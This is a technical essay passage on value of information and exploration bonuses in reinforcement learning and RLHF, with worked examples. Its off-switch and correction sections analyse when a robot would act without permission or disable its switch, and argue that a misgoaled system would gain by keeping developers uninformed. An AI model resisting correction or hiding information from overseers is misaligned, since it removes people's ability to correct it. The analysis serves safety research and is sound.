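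The theorem supports reflection when an agent's values are vague, but not when they are precise and wrong, as with a proxy that measures the wrong thing. It defines gains by the values the agent has after reflection, and London and Mohseni describe reflection as making more precise the commitments the agent already endorses. A chatbot trained to value length could reflect on what kind of length it values and find better ways to write long answers. It could satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions and gain by its own standard without its answers becoming more useful to anyone.

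### Planning to learn

In the examples so far, the agent first learns and then acts. In reinforcement learning, the agent often does both at once, because it finds out what an action is worth by trying it. A Bayes-adaptive agent treats everything it has observed so far as part of its current situation, so when it plans, it considers what it might learn from each action and how it would use that knowledge later.

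Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, describe a caterpillar that hatches on a weed. Eating there gives a reward of 21 per step. A nearby bush has a 10% chance of giving 150 per step and otherwise gives nothing. Moving between the plants reduces the reward by 5. Each step's delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, so a steady reward of 21 per step is worth 21 / (1 − 0.95) = 420 in total.

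Suppose the caterpillar goes to the bush and takes a bite. If there is food, it stays, which is worth 150 / 0.05 = 3,000. If there is none, it wastes a step, loses 5 going back, and eats at the weed from then on, which is worth about 374. The average is 0.1 × 3,000 + 0.9 × 374 = 637. Since the bite comes one step after the move, the plan is worth 0.95 × 637 − 5 = 600 from the start. That is 180 more than staying on the weed, so the caterpillar should explore.

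Another kind of agent always follows the fixed plan that looks best on its current beliefs, without considering that it will revise the plan when it learns more. It values staying on the weed at 420 and moving to the bush permanently at 280. Its beliefs about the bush are correct, but it never visits because it ignores its option to come back.

Exploring is sometimes the wrong choice. If each step of delay multiplied a reward's value by 0.8 instead of 0.95, the caterpillar would do better to stay on the weed, because the possible benefits of the bush would arrive too late to matter much.

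Lidayan and colleagues split the value of an agent's situation into two parts. The value of opportunity is what its physical position would be worth if it had learned nothing since the start. The value of information is how much its learning since then adds to or subtracts from that. On the weed, the value of opportunity is 600. If someone told the caterpillar that the bush was full of food, its expected total would rise to 2,845, a value of information of +2,245. If it learned instead that the bush was empty, the total would fall to 420, a value of information of −180.

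Bad news has a negative value under this definition because it applies after the news arrives. An agent deciding whether to listen must average over the possible news, which here gives 0.1 × 2,245 − 0.9 × 180, or about +62. This average is positive, as Good's theorem requires.

A Bayes-adaptive agent already counts what it could do with new knowledge, so adding a bonus for exploration would count the same benefit twice. Suppose the chance of food in the bush were 2% instead of 10%. Exploring would then be worth about 400 and staying 420, so the caterpillar should stay. A bonus of 30 for visiting a new place would send it to the bush anyway, at an average loss of about 20. Lidayan and colleagues say such bonuses are popular because common learning algorithms do not account for the value of information by themselves. Exact Bayes-adaptive planning is also far too slow for most real problems,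 because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

### Asking a person for permission

An AI system that is unsure what someone wants can treat that person as a source of information about it. In an assistance game, a person and an agent both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple version to study when a robot would let someone switch it off.

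The robot is considering an action but doesn't know V, the action's value to the person. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. A rational person allows the action exactly when V is positive, so the value of waiting is the average of max(V, 0) over the values V might take. This is never less than the value of either other option. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem, because the robot learns from the person's decision whether V is positive.

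For the household robot described earlier, tidying the desk had a 60% chance of gaining 10 points and a 40% chance of losing 20, or −2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0, and proposing to tidy is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the robot were instead 99% sure that tidying was welcome, tidying would be worth 9.7 and proposing 9.9, so proposing first would gain only 0.2 points. If it were certain, proposing first would gain nothing. The robot has less reason to defer when it expects to learn less from the owner's answer, which fits Cohen's argument that caution depends on expecting to learn.

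People also make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. A robot that is 99% sure that tidying is welcome would then expect 9.4 points from waiting and 9.7 from acting, so it would act without permission. It would wait only if it were less than about 97.4% sure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a driverless car takes a toddler to preschool. The car has a clear idea of what it should do, and offering the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

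When the robot's belief about V follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they show that

gain from deferring = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as V increases, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's decisions track V closely. The second is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that in the corresponding case where the robot has no uncertainty and the person sometimes errs, deferring is never optimal. Deferring yields a mixture of acting and switching off, which can't be better than choosing the better of the two.

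Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful if its designer makes it permanently unsure of what people want. In their simulations, the robot achieved the most when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified, and exaggerated uncertainty hurt its performance more when it had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn about V only from the person's decision. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. A person who reasons perfectly may still know less than the robot about what an action will do, and the robot could then have grounds to overrule a sensible decision.

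Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why the robot might not defer: it might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be guaranteed to learn what people actually prefer. For example, a robot that doubted its own updating could rationally refuse to hear its owner's answer, just as the bettor refused the forecast. The off-switch game shows that uncertainty can give an agent a reason to defer, but that reason may not last, and the robot's doubts about itself and the person may outweigh it.

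### Paying for answers

In the off-switch game, the agent can ask without penalty. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) studies an agent that loses 1 point for each question it asks while also learning about the world. At each step, the agent either pulls one of N levers or asks a person a question about one. Pulling a lever produces one of two outcomes, with a probability the agent doesn't know. The agent also doesn't know how much the person likes each outcome of each lever, and it never sees the reward its pulls earn. The person's answer to a question is a noisy yes or no.

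Jeon and Van Roy prove that several common strategies have a regret that grows in proportion to time, so that their average loss per step never shrinks to zero:

- Thompson sampling, a popular method in simpler problems, picks each action with the probability that it is the best one. Asking a question loses a point and pulling a lever never does, so a question is never the best action in itself. The agent never asks, learns nothing about the person's preferences and pulls levers at random forever.
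- An agent that explores for a fixed period and then exploits what it has learned always has some chance of having settled on the wrong lever. If it did, it never finds out.
- An agent that keeps asking at regular intervals pays for answers long after it has stopped needing them.

Information-directed sampling does better. At each step, it chooses the mix of actions that minimises

(expected regret)² / (information gained)

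The information concerns both the levers and the person's preferences, and the best mix never needs more than two actions. A question is expensive but informative, so the agent asks when its answers would teach it enough. Jeon and Van Roy prove that its total regret after T steps is at most

√(33 ln(4T)) × K^(3/4) × T^(3/4)

where K is the number of possible actions, including questions. This grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step shrinks toward zero. Each question adds at least 1 point of regret, which means that the agent must also ask less and less often.

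With 16 levers and 16 questions, the formula gives a figure higher than the worst possible regret until about a billion steps, so it is of little use for shorter runs. In an experiment on 10 random versions of this problem, the regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly with the square root of time. Two other agents explored for 3,200 or 16,000 steps, enough to try every action 100 or 500 times. They built up a lot of regret while exploring and still sometimes missed the best lever.

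Jeon and Van Roy's result against exploring first depends on the exploration period staying fixed as the total time T grows. A developer who knew T in advance could lengthen the period, for instance in proportion to T^(2/3), and the average loss would then also shrink toward zero. The result applies most strongly to a developer who collects a set amount of human feedback before release and never asks again.

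Language-model assistants face a similar decision when someone makes an ambiguous request. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant called REVOIR that estimates whether a question is worth asking. It lists several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. For each possible meaning, it simulates the user's answer, updates the weights and estimates how good its best response would then be. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering the question.

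On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences. An assistant that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 percentage points higher than an assistant that always asked. Extra answers should not make an ideal agent worse, so that assistant may have used them badly, or REVOIR may have been better at choosing what to do.

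When users could easily correct a wrong answer afterwards, REVOIR often answered first and waited for a correction. Ordinary reasoning models adapted less well, and asked fewer clarifying questions the longer they reasoned. But a language model simulated the users in these experiments, so the results may not carry over to people, whose answers are often vaguer. REVOIR also uses a language model to score possible responses, because it cannot observe the user's true reward. Any systematic error in those scores will carry over into its estimate of the value of asking a question.

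An agent can decide whether to ask the user a question by weighing the expected gain against the user's effort. The main alternative is to ask whenever its confidence falls below a threshold. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on tasks that included medical diagnosis and booking flights. Weighing gain against effort matched or beat the best thresholds the researchers could find by hand. A threshold doesn't account for the stakes, and a 10% chance of error matters far more in a diagnosis than in a game of 20 Questions.

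Whether a question is worth asking can also depend on what else the person is doing. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. If an agent searches for a missing fact itself, the person remains free to help with other tasks, but the search takes time that the agent could have spent on independent work. If it asks, it can continue that work while it waits. The right choice therefore depends on the whole workload, which a fixed penalty per question doesn't account for.

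### Information for the people who correct the agent

An agent that calculates the value of information by its current goal will look for information that helps it achieve that goal, which may not include evidence that the goal is wrong. Suppose developers train a system on mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit, and the system learns to seek green arrows instead of exits. In a larger maze where the arrow isn't at the exit, the system has good reason to explore, because knowing the layout helps it reach the arrow. But it has no reason to find out whether its developers wanted it to reach the arrow or the exit, so exploring makes it more capable without making its goal more accurate.

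Its developers would prefer a system that also looks for information that would help them correct its objective. It could, for example, point out that the arrow and the exit are now in different places and ask which one matters. One way to get this behaviour is to make the system uncertain between the two goals. The answer would then help the system pursue its own objective, so it will ask when enough is at stake to justify asking. But this faces the two problems Shah raised. The right goal may be missing from the system's list, and the system may misread people's answers.

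Another way is to build a system that doesn't mind having its goal changed and that values information by how much it helps the people changing the goal. Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that an ordinary agent would behave this way. Good pointed out in 1974 that his argument doesn't extend to deciding whether someone else should learn more before making a decision, because the other person may use the information in ways the agent expects to be worse. A system that was certain it should seek arrows would expect well-informed developers to redirect it to the exit, so keeping them uninformed would serve its goal better. Its willingness to help with corrections would have to come from something other than that goal, and it is unclear how developers could train a system to have this willingness or check that they had succeeded.

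## When is an information bonus a good substitute for the value of information?

Designers add information bonuses mainly because exact Bayes-adaptive planning takes too much computation. According to the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), an exact planner has to consider Sᵗ combinations of situation and knowledge after t steps if the environment has S situations and any of them can follow any other. With 5 situations and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (2014) describes exact planning as intractable even for tiny environments.

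An agent can save computation by planning as if its beliefs would never change. The caterpillar planned this way and stayed on the weed, although exploring was worth more. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) adds a bonus to poorly understood actions to make up for the value of information that such plans ignore. With a single bonus of about 346 for the first visit to the bush, the caterpillar would explore exactly when it is worthwhile, which is whenever the chance of food in the bush is above 2.8%.

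But the right bonus depends on the rest of the problem. If each step of delay multiplied a reward by 0.8 instead of 0.95, the right bonus would be about 45, and a bonus of 346 would send the caterpillar to the bush no matter how unlikely it was to find food there. To calculate the right bonus, a designer has to solve the planning problem that the bonus was supposed to avoid. So designers usually base the bonus on something easy to measure, such as how often the agent has tried an action.

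### The upper-confidence rule

The best-known rule of this kind is for an agent that chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. Each action pays a random reward between 0 and 1, and the agent doesn't know the averages. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version that Auer and colleagues published in 2002. The agent first tries every action once. At each later step t, it takes the action with the highest

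average reward so far + √(3 ln t / (2N))

where N is the number of times it has tried that action. The second term is the width, and the true average is very unlikely to exceed the sum.

Suppose that after 100 steps the agent has tried one action 80 times, with an average reward of 0.60, and another 20 times, with an average of 0.45. The widths are 0.29 and 0.59, so the scores are 0.89 and 1.04, and the agent takes the second action. Four times as many trials would halve a width. The logarithm makes the width grow slowly for an action the agent isn't taking, so the agent eventually returns to an action whose early rewards were low by chance. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an action can score highly because its average reward is high or because the agent has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to try it.

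The main argument for optimism is that acting on an overestimate corrects it, while an underestimate can last. An agent that overrates an untried action tries it, sees disappointing rewards and lowers its estimate, and its uncertainty about the action also shrinks. If the agent underrates the action, it avoids it and never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate.

It also limits how much the agent can lose. Suppose every true average lies within one width of its estimate. The chosen action has the highest upper limit, so that limit is at least as high as the best action's true average. The chosen action's true average is no lower than its lower limit, so it falls short of the best by at most the distance between its two limits. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses this property to analyse the rule. The agent stops taking a worse action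 once the distance between that action's limits is smaller than Δ, the gap between its true average and the best one. In a run of T steps, this takes at most about 6 ln T / Δ² trials of the worse action. For a gap of 0.1, that is about 5,500 trials in 10,000 steps and about 8,300 in a million, an increase of only 50% for a run a hundred times as long.

Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis*, shows that the guarantees for several such rules require every estimate to stay, with high probability, within a certain distance of the true value, and that distance must shrink as trials accumulate. This condition can fail if the agent predicts rewards with a model of the wrong form. More trials then shrink the allowed distance without removing the model's error, and regret can grow in proportion to time. Regret still grows only logarithmically if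 the model is exactly right about the best action and its error for every other action is less than half the gap between that action's expected reward and the best action's.

A proxy can cause the same failure. If each trial returns a proxy score, the agent's average for an action approaches that action's average proxy score, regardless of its true value. The agent grows confident and stops exploring. If the wrong action has the highest average proxy score, the agent loses true value at every step from then on.

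### The size of the bonus

Suppose an agent adds k standard deviations to the corrected estimates of projects A and B:

A: 9 + 0.89k

B: 6.2 + 1.79k

The agent funds B instead of A once k exceeds about 3.1, regardless of what the information is worth. So it funds B when k is 4 even if it will never fund another project, and funds A when k is 2 even if it has thousands of similar choices ahead.

The value of the information depends on those later choices. Suppose that funding B once reveals its exact value, and that the agent will face the same choice again. Funding B loses 2.8 points on average the first time, and knowing B's value gains about 0.045 points at each later choice. The agent therefore needs at least 63 later choices for the gains to exceed the loss. The last column of the table gives the k at which B's bonus exceeds A's by the value of the information.

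| Later choices | Value of learning B's value | Matching k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 45 | 50 |

No fixed k is right for all of these rows. The upper-confidence rule raises k slowly as time passes. Its width is at least 5 times the typical error of the average at step 100, and at least 9 times at step one million. It is this wide because the rule has to work without any knowledge of what such actions are usually worth. An agent that knows how the values of projects vary can often explore less.

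One alternative is to use an estimate of the value of information as the bonus. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that Dearden and colleagues proposed in 1999. For each action, the agent estimates how much it would gain, on average, if it learned that action's exact long-run value and could change its choice. For a single choice between A and B, this bonus would be 0.045 for B and almost nothing for A, so the agent would fund A. The method's main weakness is that it looks only one step ahead, and information sometimes has to accumulate before it is useful. For example, one more rough test of B is worth about 0.00001 points, but ten more are worth about 0.015, so an agent that values one test at a time may never start testing.

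### Bonuses based on information gain

Another common bonus is the amount of information an action is expected to yield. Active inference is a theory, originally from neuroscience, in which an agent perceives and acts to reduce the mismatch between its internal model and the world. The agent chooses the plan with the lowest expected free energy, which falls as the agent expects to observe more of what it prefers and to gain more information.

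*Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares an exact planner with two simpler ones that plan as if they would learn nothing from future observations. One of the simpler planners adds information gain to its reward as a bonus. For each simpler planner, the paper derives an upper limit on its loss relative to the exact one. The bonus lowers this limit, but perhaps not by much. If the largest reward is 1 and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.95, the bonus removes about 5% of the part of the limit that depends on information. A lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that every step yields at least 2 nats of information, about as much as three yes-or-no answers, and that rewards are large enough to keep the agent from being distracted by information.

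That last assumption concerns the exchange rate between nats and points of reward. In *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove that no fixed rate works in the long run for an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action. The information from one more trial shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of trials so far, but the typical error of an estimate shrinks only as 1/√n. After 100 tosses of a fair coin, the estimated chance of heads is typically off by 0.05, and the next toss yields about 0.005 nats. After 10,000 tosses, the typical error is 0.005, and the next toss yields about 0.00005 nats. At 10 points per nat, the bonus would equal the typical error after 100 tosses but only a tenth of it after 10,000.

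If the best action happens to give poor rewards early on, the agent switches to another action, and a bonus this small never makes it switch back. Kandemir and Çelikok construct a small environment, with four situations and two actions, in which this happens with a probability of at least 1 in 24. The agent then takes the best action only a limited number of times, however long the run, so its expected regret grows in proportion to time. The environment depends on the agent's exchange rate, so this is a worst case and not a typical one.

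Kolter and Ng proved a similar result in 2009, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports. If an agent's bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, there is some environment where the agent has more than a 15% chance of falling short of the best policy for an unlimited number of steps. But they also proved that an agent with a suitable 1/n bonus soon does nearly as well as an exact Bayesian planner.

The two results are compatible because an exact planner may also settle on an action that isn't the best. When each step of delay multiplied rewards by 0.8 and the bush had a 10% chance of containing food, the caterpillar was right to stay on the weed. If the bush was full, the caterpillar lost 129 points at every step, so its regret would grow forever. A bonus that shrinks as 1/n is therefore a poor choice for an agent that must eventually find the best action, but it can be a reasonable substitute for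 the value of information if the agent is impatient and its prior is sound.

Taking the square root of the information gain fixes the long-run failure because the bonus shrinks as 1/√n. Kandemir and Çelikok multiply this root by the range of values the agent might obtain later and by a factor that grows slowly with time. With this bonus, regret grows roughly with the square root of time. If the root is too high, the bonus shrinks too slowly. With a fourth root, regret in some environments grows at least as fast as time to the power 3/4.

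When the goal is fixed, even the repaired bonus has no advantage over a value-specific width, which measures only the uncertainty that matters for that goal. Suppose an action leads to one of 100 rooms with unknown probabilities, and all the rooms have the same value. Learning the probabilities provides a lot of information but can't change the value of the action. In general, the regret guarantee for the information bonus is looser by a factor of the square root of the number of possible next situations, which is 10 for 100 rooms.

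Information gain does better when someone chooses the goal after seeing the agent's data. By chance, the agent will have seen some rooms less often than expected, so it will underestimate their probability. A value-specific width is reliable for any goal chosen in advance, but an opponent who has seen the data can pick a goal that gives reward only in those rooms. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that the regret of a leading value-specific method can then grow almost in proportion to time. With a suitable prior, the square-root bonus accounts for errors about all the rooms at once, so it stays optimistic for every goal. Older methods that limit the total error across outcomes give the same protection.

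This protection comes with higher regret when an opponent who knows the environment picks the goals during the run. In the worst case, in an environment with 10,000 situations, any agent's regret is about 10 times as high as under a fixed goal, and it is about 100 times as high if the agent ignores what past goals reveal about the environment. Past goals reveal something because the opponent uses its knowledge of the environment to pick them. Regret does not increase in this way if someone sets the goals before the run begins.

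This is relevant to agents whose measure of value may change. Developers who watch a robot and then revise its reward also choose a goal after seeing the data, although they aren't trying to exploit its ignorance. Such a robot has some reason to learn about parts of its environment that don't matter to its present goal.

### When the reward itself is uncertain

In these results, the agent is mainly unsure what its actions will cause. A bonus can also reward actions whose value is in doubt. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from comparisons between pairs of short clips. They fitted three reward models to the comparisons and gave the robot

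average of the three predictions + β × standard deviation of the three predictions

where β started at 0.05 and shrank during training. A program that knew the true reward made the comparisons in place of a person.

The bonus helped most when comparisons were scarce. With 500 comparisons, the success rate at closing a window rose from 86% to 99%. With 2,500, the success rate at unlocking a door rose from 64% to 80%, but the five runs behind each door-unlocking figure varied by more than 40 percentage points. Robots with this bonus also learned faster than robots with bonuses for unfamiliar situations, and in the door-opening task, their reward models ended up closer to the true reward. Here β corresponds to k, and a β of 0.05 would never lead an agent to choose B over A. But even a bonus this small can affect how a robot behaves when it makes many choices between nearly equal actions.

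Disagreement between models can also reflect chance, which more comparisons won't remove. *UBP2* (2026), a more recent method for the same kind of training, separates uncertainty due to chance from reducible uncertainty in its reward models, and uses only the reducible part to guide exploration. It also explores where its predictions about the environment and long-run value are uncertain, but doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in those predictions.

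Exploration is harder for chatbots because there are so many possible answers. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain in rounds, but if the chatbot would write the best answer only once in a million attempts, the raters will probably never see it. Several teams have therefore added an exploratory bonus when training the reward model. In theory, the reward model should fit the comparisons and also maximize the highest total the chatbot could achieve, where the total is the average reward minus the KL penalty.

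Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that this bonus has no effect on which chatbots the training can produce. The reward model can satisfy the bonus by adding the same amount to every answer's score, and only differences between scores affect the chatbot. The bonus does harm when training uses any of several other penalties for moving away from the reference model, because it then favours answers that the reference model already gives often. The earlier methods still worked to some extent because their code used approximations that departed from the theory.

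The replacement that Li and colleagues propose pushes probability toward answers the reference model rarely gives. One version, for instance, penalises the chatbot for giving high probability to the reference model's common answers. They tested three versions with the standard KL penalty:

| Test | No bonus | Earlier bonuses | New bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model, Mistral | 78.4% | 77.6–79.7% | 79.7–81.0% |
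| Win rate against the starting model, Llama | 73.1% | 71.6–74.2% | 74.3–75.0% |
| Average on three mathematics tests, Qwen | 56.9% | not tested | 61.9–62.8% |

The gains in win rate are small, and the answers became only slightly more varied. The gain is larger in mathematics, where the researchers removed about 5,000 training problems that the model could solve within two attempts, leaving 12,000 that it rarely solved. A program checked the answers during training. This larger gain fits the idea that optimism helps most when good answers are rare, but the test also favoured a model that varies its answers, because a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct.

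The size of the bonus mattered here too, but performance was stable across a wide range, from a millionth to a hundredth of the main training objective. A larger bonus interfered with training, and a smaller one had no effect.

These bonuses use rarity as a stand-in for uncertainty, so they encourage rare answers whether they are good or bad. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse a bonus that measures uncertainty more directly. It is large when two reward models that agree on past comparisons could still disagree about a new one. Each round, the agent collects a new comparison, refits its reward model and recalculates the bonus. They prove that regret then grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of the models under consideration and that the comparisons reflect it, so it doesn't cover raters who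 favour the wrong thing. Calculating the uncertainty every round can also take a lot of computation, which partly defeats the purpose of using a bonus.

### When optimism pays

The formula that Hahami and colleagues derived can either add a variance term or subtract it, and the right choice depends on what happens after the agent acts. Adding the term makes the agent optimistic, which helps if the action is then evaluated by something better than the proxy, the agent can tolerate a bad outcome, and it has enough later choices to use what it learns.

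The reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained all overrated answers that contained lists. If a chatbot tries an answer with a list and the same models score it, the score stays high and training produces more lists. If people judge the answer instead, they don't favour the list, and the developers can correct the models. Wu and colleagues draw a similar contrast. When developers collect all their data beforehand and the data are sparse, the reward model's scores for unfamiliar answers are unreliable, and the chatbot moves toward answers whose scores are too high. In the experiments on ensembles by Coste and colleagues, no new judgements arrived during training, so a bonus for disagreement would have had nothing to correct it. New judgements did arrive during training in the experiments by Liang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, so the success of optimism there is compatible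 with the success of pessimism in the experiments by Coste and colleagues.

How much the agent can risk to learn about B depends on the worst outcomes as well as the average one. Suppose that funding B for the first time also carried a 1% chance of losing 1,000 points. The expected loss from trying B would rise from 2.8 to 12.8 points, and the agent would need at least 284 later choices to recover it instead of 63. If the loss would bankrupt the agent, it would have no later choices in which to use what it learned.

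A developer can be optimistic about uncertain answers at one stage and pessimistic at another. Reviewing a strange medical answer takes a paid expert a few minutes, but showing it to a patient could cause serious harm. So it makes sense to favour uncertain answers when choosing what the expert reviews, and to hold them back when choosing what patients see. *UBP2* similarly explores while it can still ask for preferences, then switches to a policy based on what it has learned.

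A judge that is better than the proxy may still be flawed. If raters prefer long answers, they will approve the longer answers that a bonus uncovers, and the agent will become more confident in the mistaken view that longer answers are better. In the chatbot experiments by Li and colleagues, the judge during training was itself a reward model. When GPT-4 compared the Llama chatbots' answers on a separate set of prompts, the version trained without a bonus scored 25.7%, and the three trained with the new bonuses scored 24.9%, 26.1% and 28.3%.

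## How do novelty and information bonuses distort an agent's priorities?

A novelty or information bonus meant to help an agent reach its goal also gives it something else to pursue. The agent will collect the bonus wherever that is easiest, which may be somewhere useless to its designer. It may watch random noise, gather facts irrelevant to its task, prolong its learning because each step is rewarded, or neglect a task that earns less reward than exploring.

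### Paying for noise

A common novelty bonus rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model to predict what it will observe after each action, and it gets a larger bonus when the model is wrong. Predictions are usually poor in unfamiliar places and improve with each visit, so the bonus should keep the agent moving to new places.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 simulated environments. In 75% of the Atari games, one version scored higher than an agent acting at random, although the score played no part in its training. In a few games, the curious agents did worse than random ones. The agents avoided dying, because death sent them back to a starting point they could already predict. When two curious agents played Pong against each other, their rallies grew so long that the game software broke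 down. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and success often go together in games because designers place new sights where they want players to go, so games may be a favourable test.

Prediction error can also stay high because the outcome is random, in which case learning can't reduce it. One standard bonus is −log₂ of the probability that the agent's model gave to what happened. If a button switches a television to one of 16 channels at random, each press gives a bonus of 4 bits, even to an agent with a perfect model. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.95, the bonuses from pressing the button forever add up to 80 bits. A corridor that always leads to the same room gives no bonus once the agent knows where it leads.

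Burda and colleagues tested this "noisy TV", a well-known thought experiment, in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the room furthest from the start. Agents without a bonus never found the reward, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television and an action that changed its channel at random, learning became drastically slower, though in long runs some agents still learned to reach the reward consistently. Events that aren't truly random will also stay unpredictable if the agent's model is too simple or the agent can't see everything that matters.

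### An alarm that curious agents don't inspect

Rewarding rarity instead of prediction error doesn't solve the problem. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, show this with an imaginary machine. Its alarm rings once after an unknown delay, or never rings. When the agent starts the machine, it makes a permanent choice between two modes:

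- Inspection mode immediately reveals whether the alarm will ever ring. The display then stays off.
- Play mode keeps the display on but doesn't answer that question. At every other step, the display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses, and a colour that depends on a fair coin.

The agent can observe the alarm in both modes and already knows how the display works. An agent that inspected could therefore write a realistic record of a session in play mode by copying its observations of the alarm and tossing a coin for the colours. An agent that played could not write a realistic record of an inspection. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, so the agent would have to guess what the inspection would have revealed. Viteri and colleagues say that one policy explores better than another if its record can be used to reproduce what the other would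 have observed, to any desired accuracy, but not vice versa.

The machine's observations come in four types. A count-based bonus gives the agent 1/√n points the nth time it observes a given type. After an inspection, almost every observation is of the same type, so the bonus shrinks quickly. In play mode, the observations are spread over several types, so it shrinks more slowly. Over 1,000 steps, the agent earns at most 64 points if it inspects, and about 104 if it presses one button repeatedly in play mode.

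Viteri and colleagues prove that every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection in any run of 64 steps or more. The switch may also happen in shorter runs, which their proof does not cover. A bonus that shrinks as 1/√n can keep an agent from abandoning a good action too early, but here the agent still makes the wrong choice.

Prediction-error rewards lead the agent to the same choice, play mode, no matter how heavily it discounts the future. At startup, each mode gives 2 bits of surprise on average. In inspection mode, one of those bits reveals whether the alarm will ring, whereas in play mode both are noise. After that, each colour on the display gives another bit, and a dark display gives none. If each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.95, play mode is worth at least 9.7 bits more than inspection mode.

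Empowerment, another popular reward, measures how much an agent's actions can influence a later observation. The buttons control the digit in play mode but have no effect after an inspection. An agent that maximises its long-run empowerment therefore also skips the inspection, keeping control of a digit that doesn't matter instead of getting the answer about the alarm.

These proofs describe agents that maximise the bonus perfectly and have no other reward. Reward from a task could outweigh the bonus from the display, and a real learning algorithm might never find the best way to collect that bonus.

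### Paying for each step of learning

An agent can avoid the noisy TV if its reward depends on how much its beliefs change. It already knows that the display's colours are random, so seeing another colour teaches it nothing. Viteri and colleagues examined four rewards of this type, and all four favour inspecting the alarm if the agent discounts future rewards.

Two of the four fail in another example, which has 16 equally likely worlds that differ in four yes-or-no facts. The agent can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Without discounting, the rewards add up to:

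| Reward for each change in beliefs | Four facts at once | Three facts, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | 4 | 3 |
| Squared changes in probability (Brier) | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Absolute changes in probability | 1.88 | 3 |
| Squared changes in the square root of probability (Hellinger) | 1.50 | 1.76 |

An agent with either of the last two rewards prefers to learn less. For example, learning one fact rules out half the remaining worlds and doubles the probability of the others. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, the agent gets 1 for this, whether 16 worlds remain or only 4. Learning everything at once gives it at most 2, because that is the maximum for any single update. The agent therefore gets more reward by learning gradually, even if it learns less in the end. This preference persists with discounting if each step of delay multiplies rewards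 by at least 0.9.

Information gain does not have this flaw, because the expected gains from successive updates add up to the expected overall fall in uncertainty, whatever path the agent took. Expected Brier rewards add up in the same way, but with a different measure of uncertainty. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that explores better always earns a higher undiscounted total of either reward.

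With infinitely many possible worlds, this guarantee can fail. An agent that listens to the alarm machine forever will eventually hear any alarm that rings, so its total information approaches 2 bits whether or not it inspects. If it values only the undiscounted total over an endless run, it therefore has no reason to inspect. Discounting or any fixed deadline restores the preference for inspection.

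Viteri and colleagues also construct a score that passes their test in every case. It adds up the errors the agent would make in reproducing other policies' records. No algorithm can calculate this score for every policy. In small planning problems, a simplified version led to lower errors than the Brier reward in 18 of 22 cases and higher errors in two. But the researchers designed the presentation and controls after looking at these cases, and an earlier benchmark had shown no wins over the Brier reward.

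### Paying for facts that don't matter

Even a reward that passes this test can waste an agent's time, because the test ignores how important each fact is. Suppose an agent can either open one of a million sealed envelopes, each containing the result of an old coin toss, or check a batch of medicine that has a 1% chance of being contaminated. Each envelope provides 1 bit of true and lasting knowledge. The check provides only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer is so likely to be no. An agent rewarded for each bit would open all million envelopes before checking the medicine.

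The value of information gives the opposite ranking. No decision depends on the old coin tosses, so the envelopes are worth nothing, while the check could prevent deaths. Lidayan and colleagues make the same point about television. An agent that has watched a lot of it may have learned from it, but that knowledge has no value unless it helps the agent earn more reward.

A designer could reward the agent only for information relevant to its goal, but this works only if the goal is right and the designer won't change it later.

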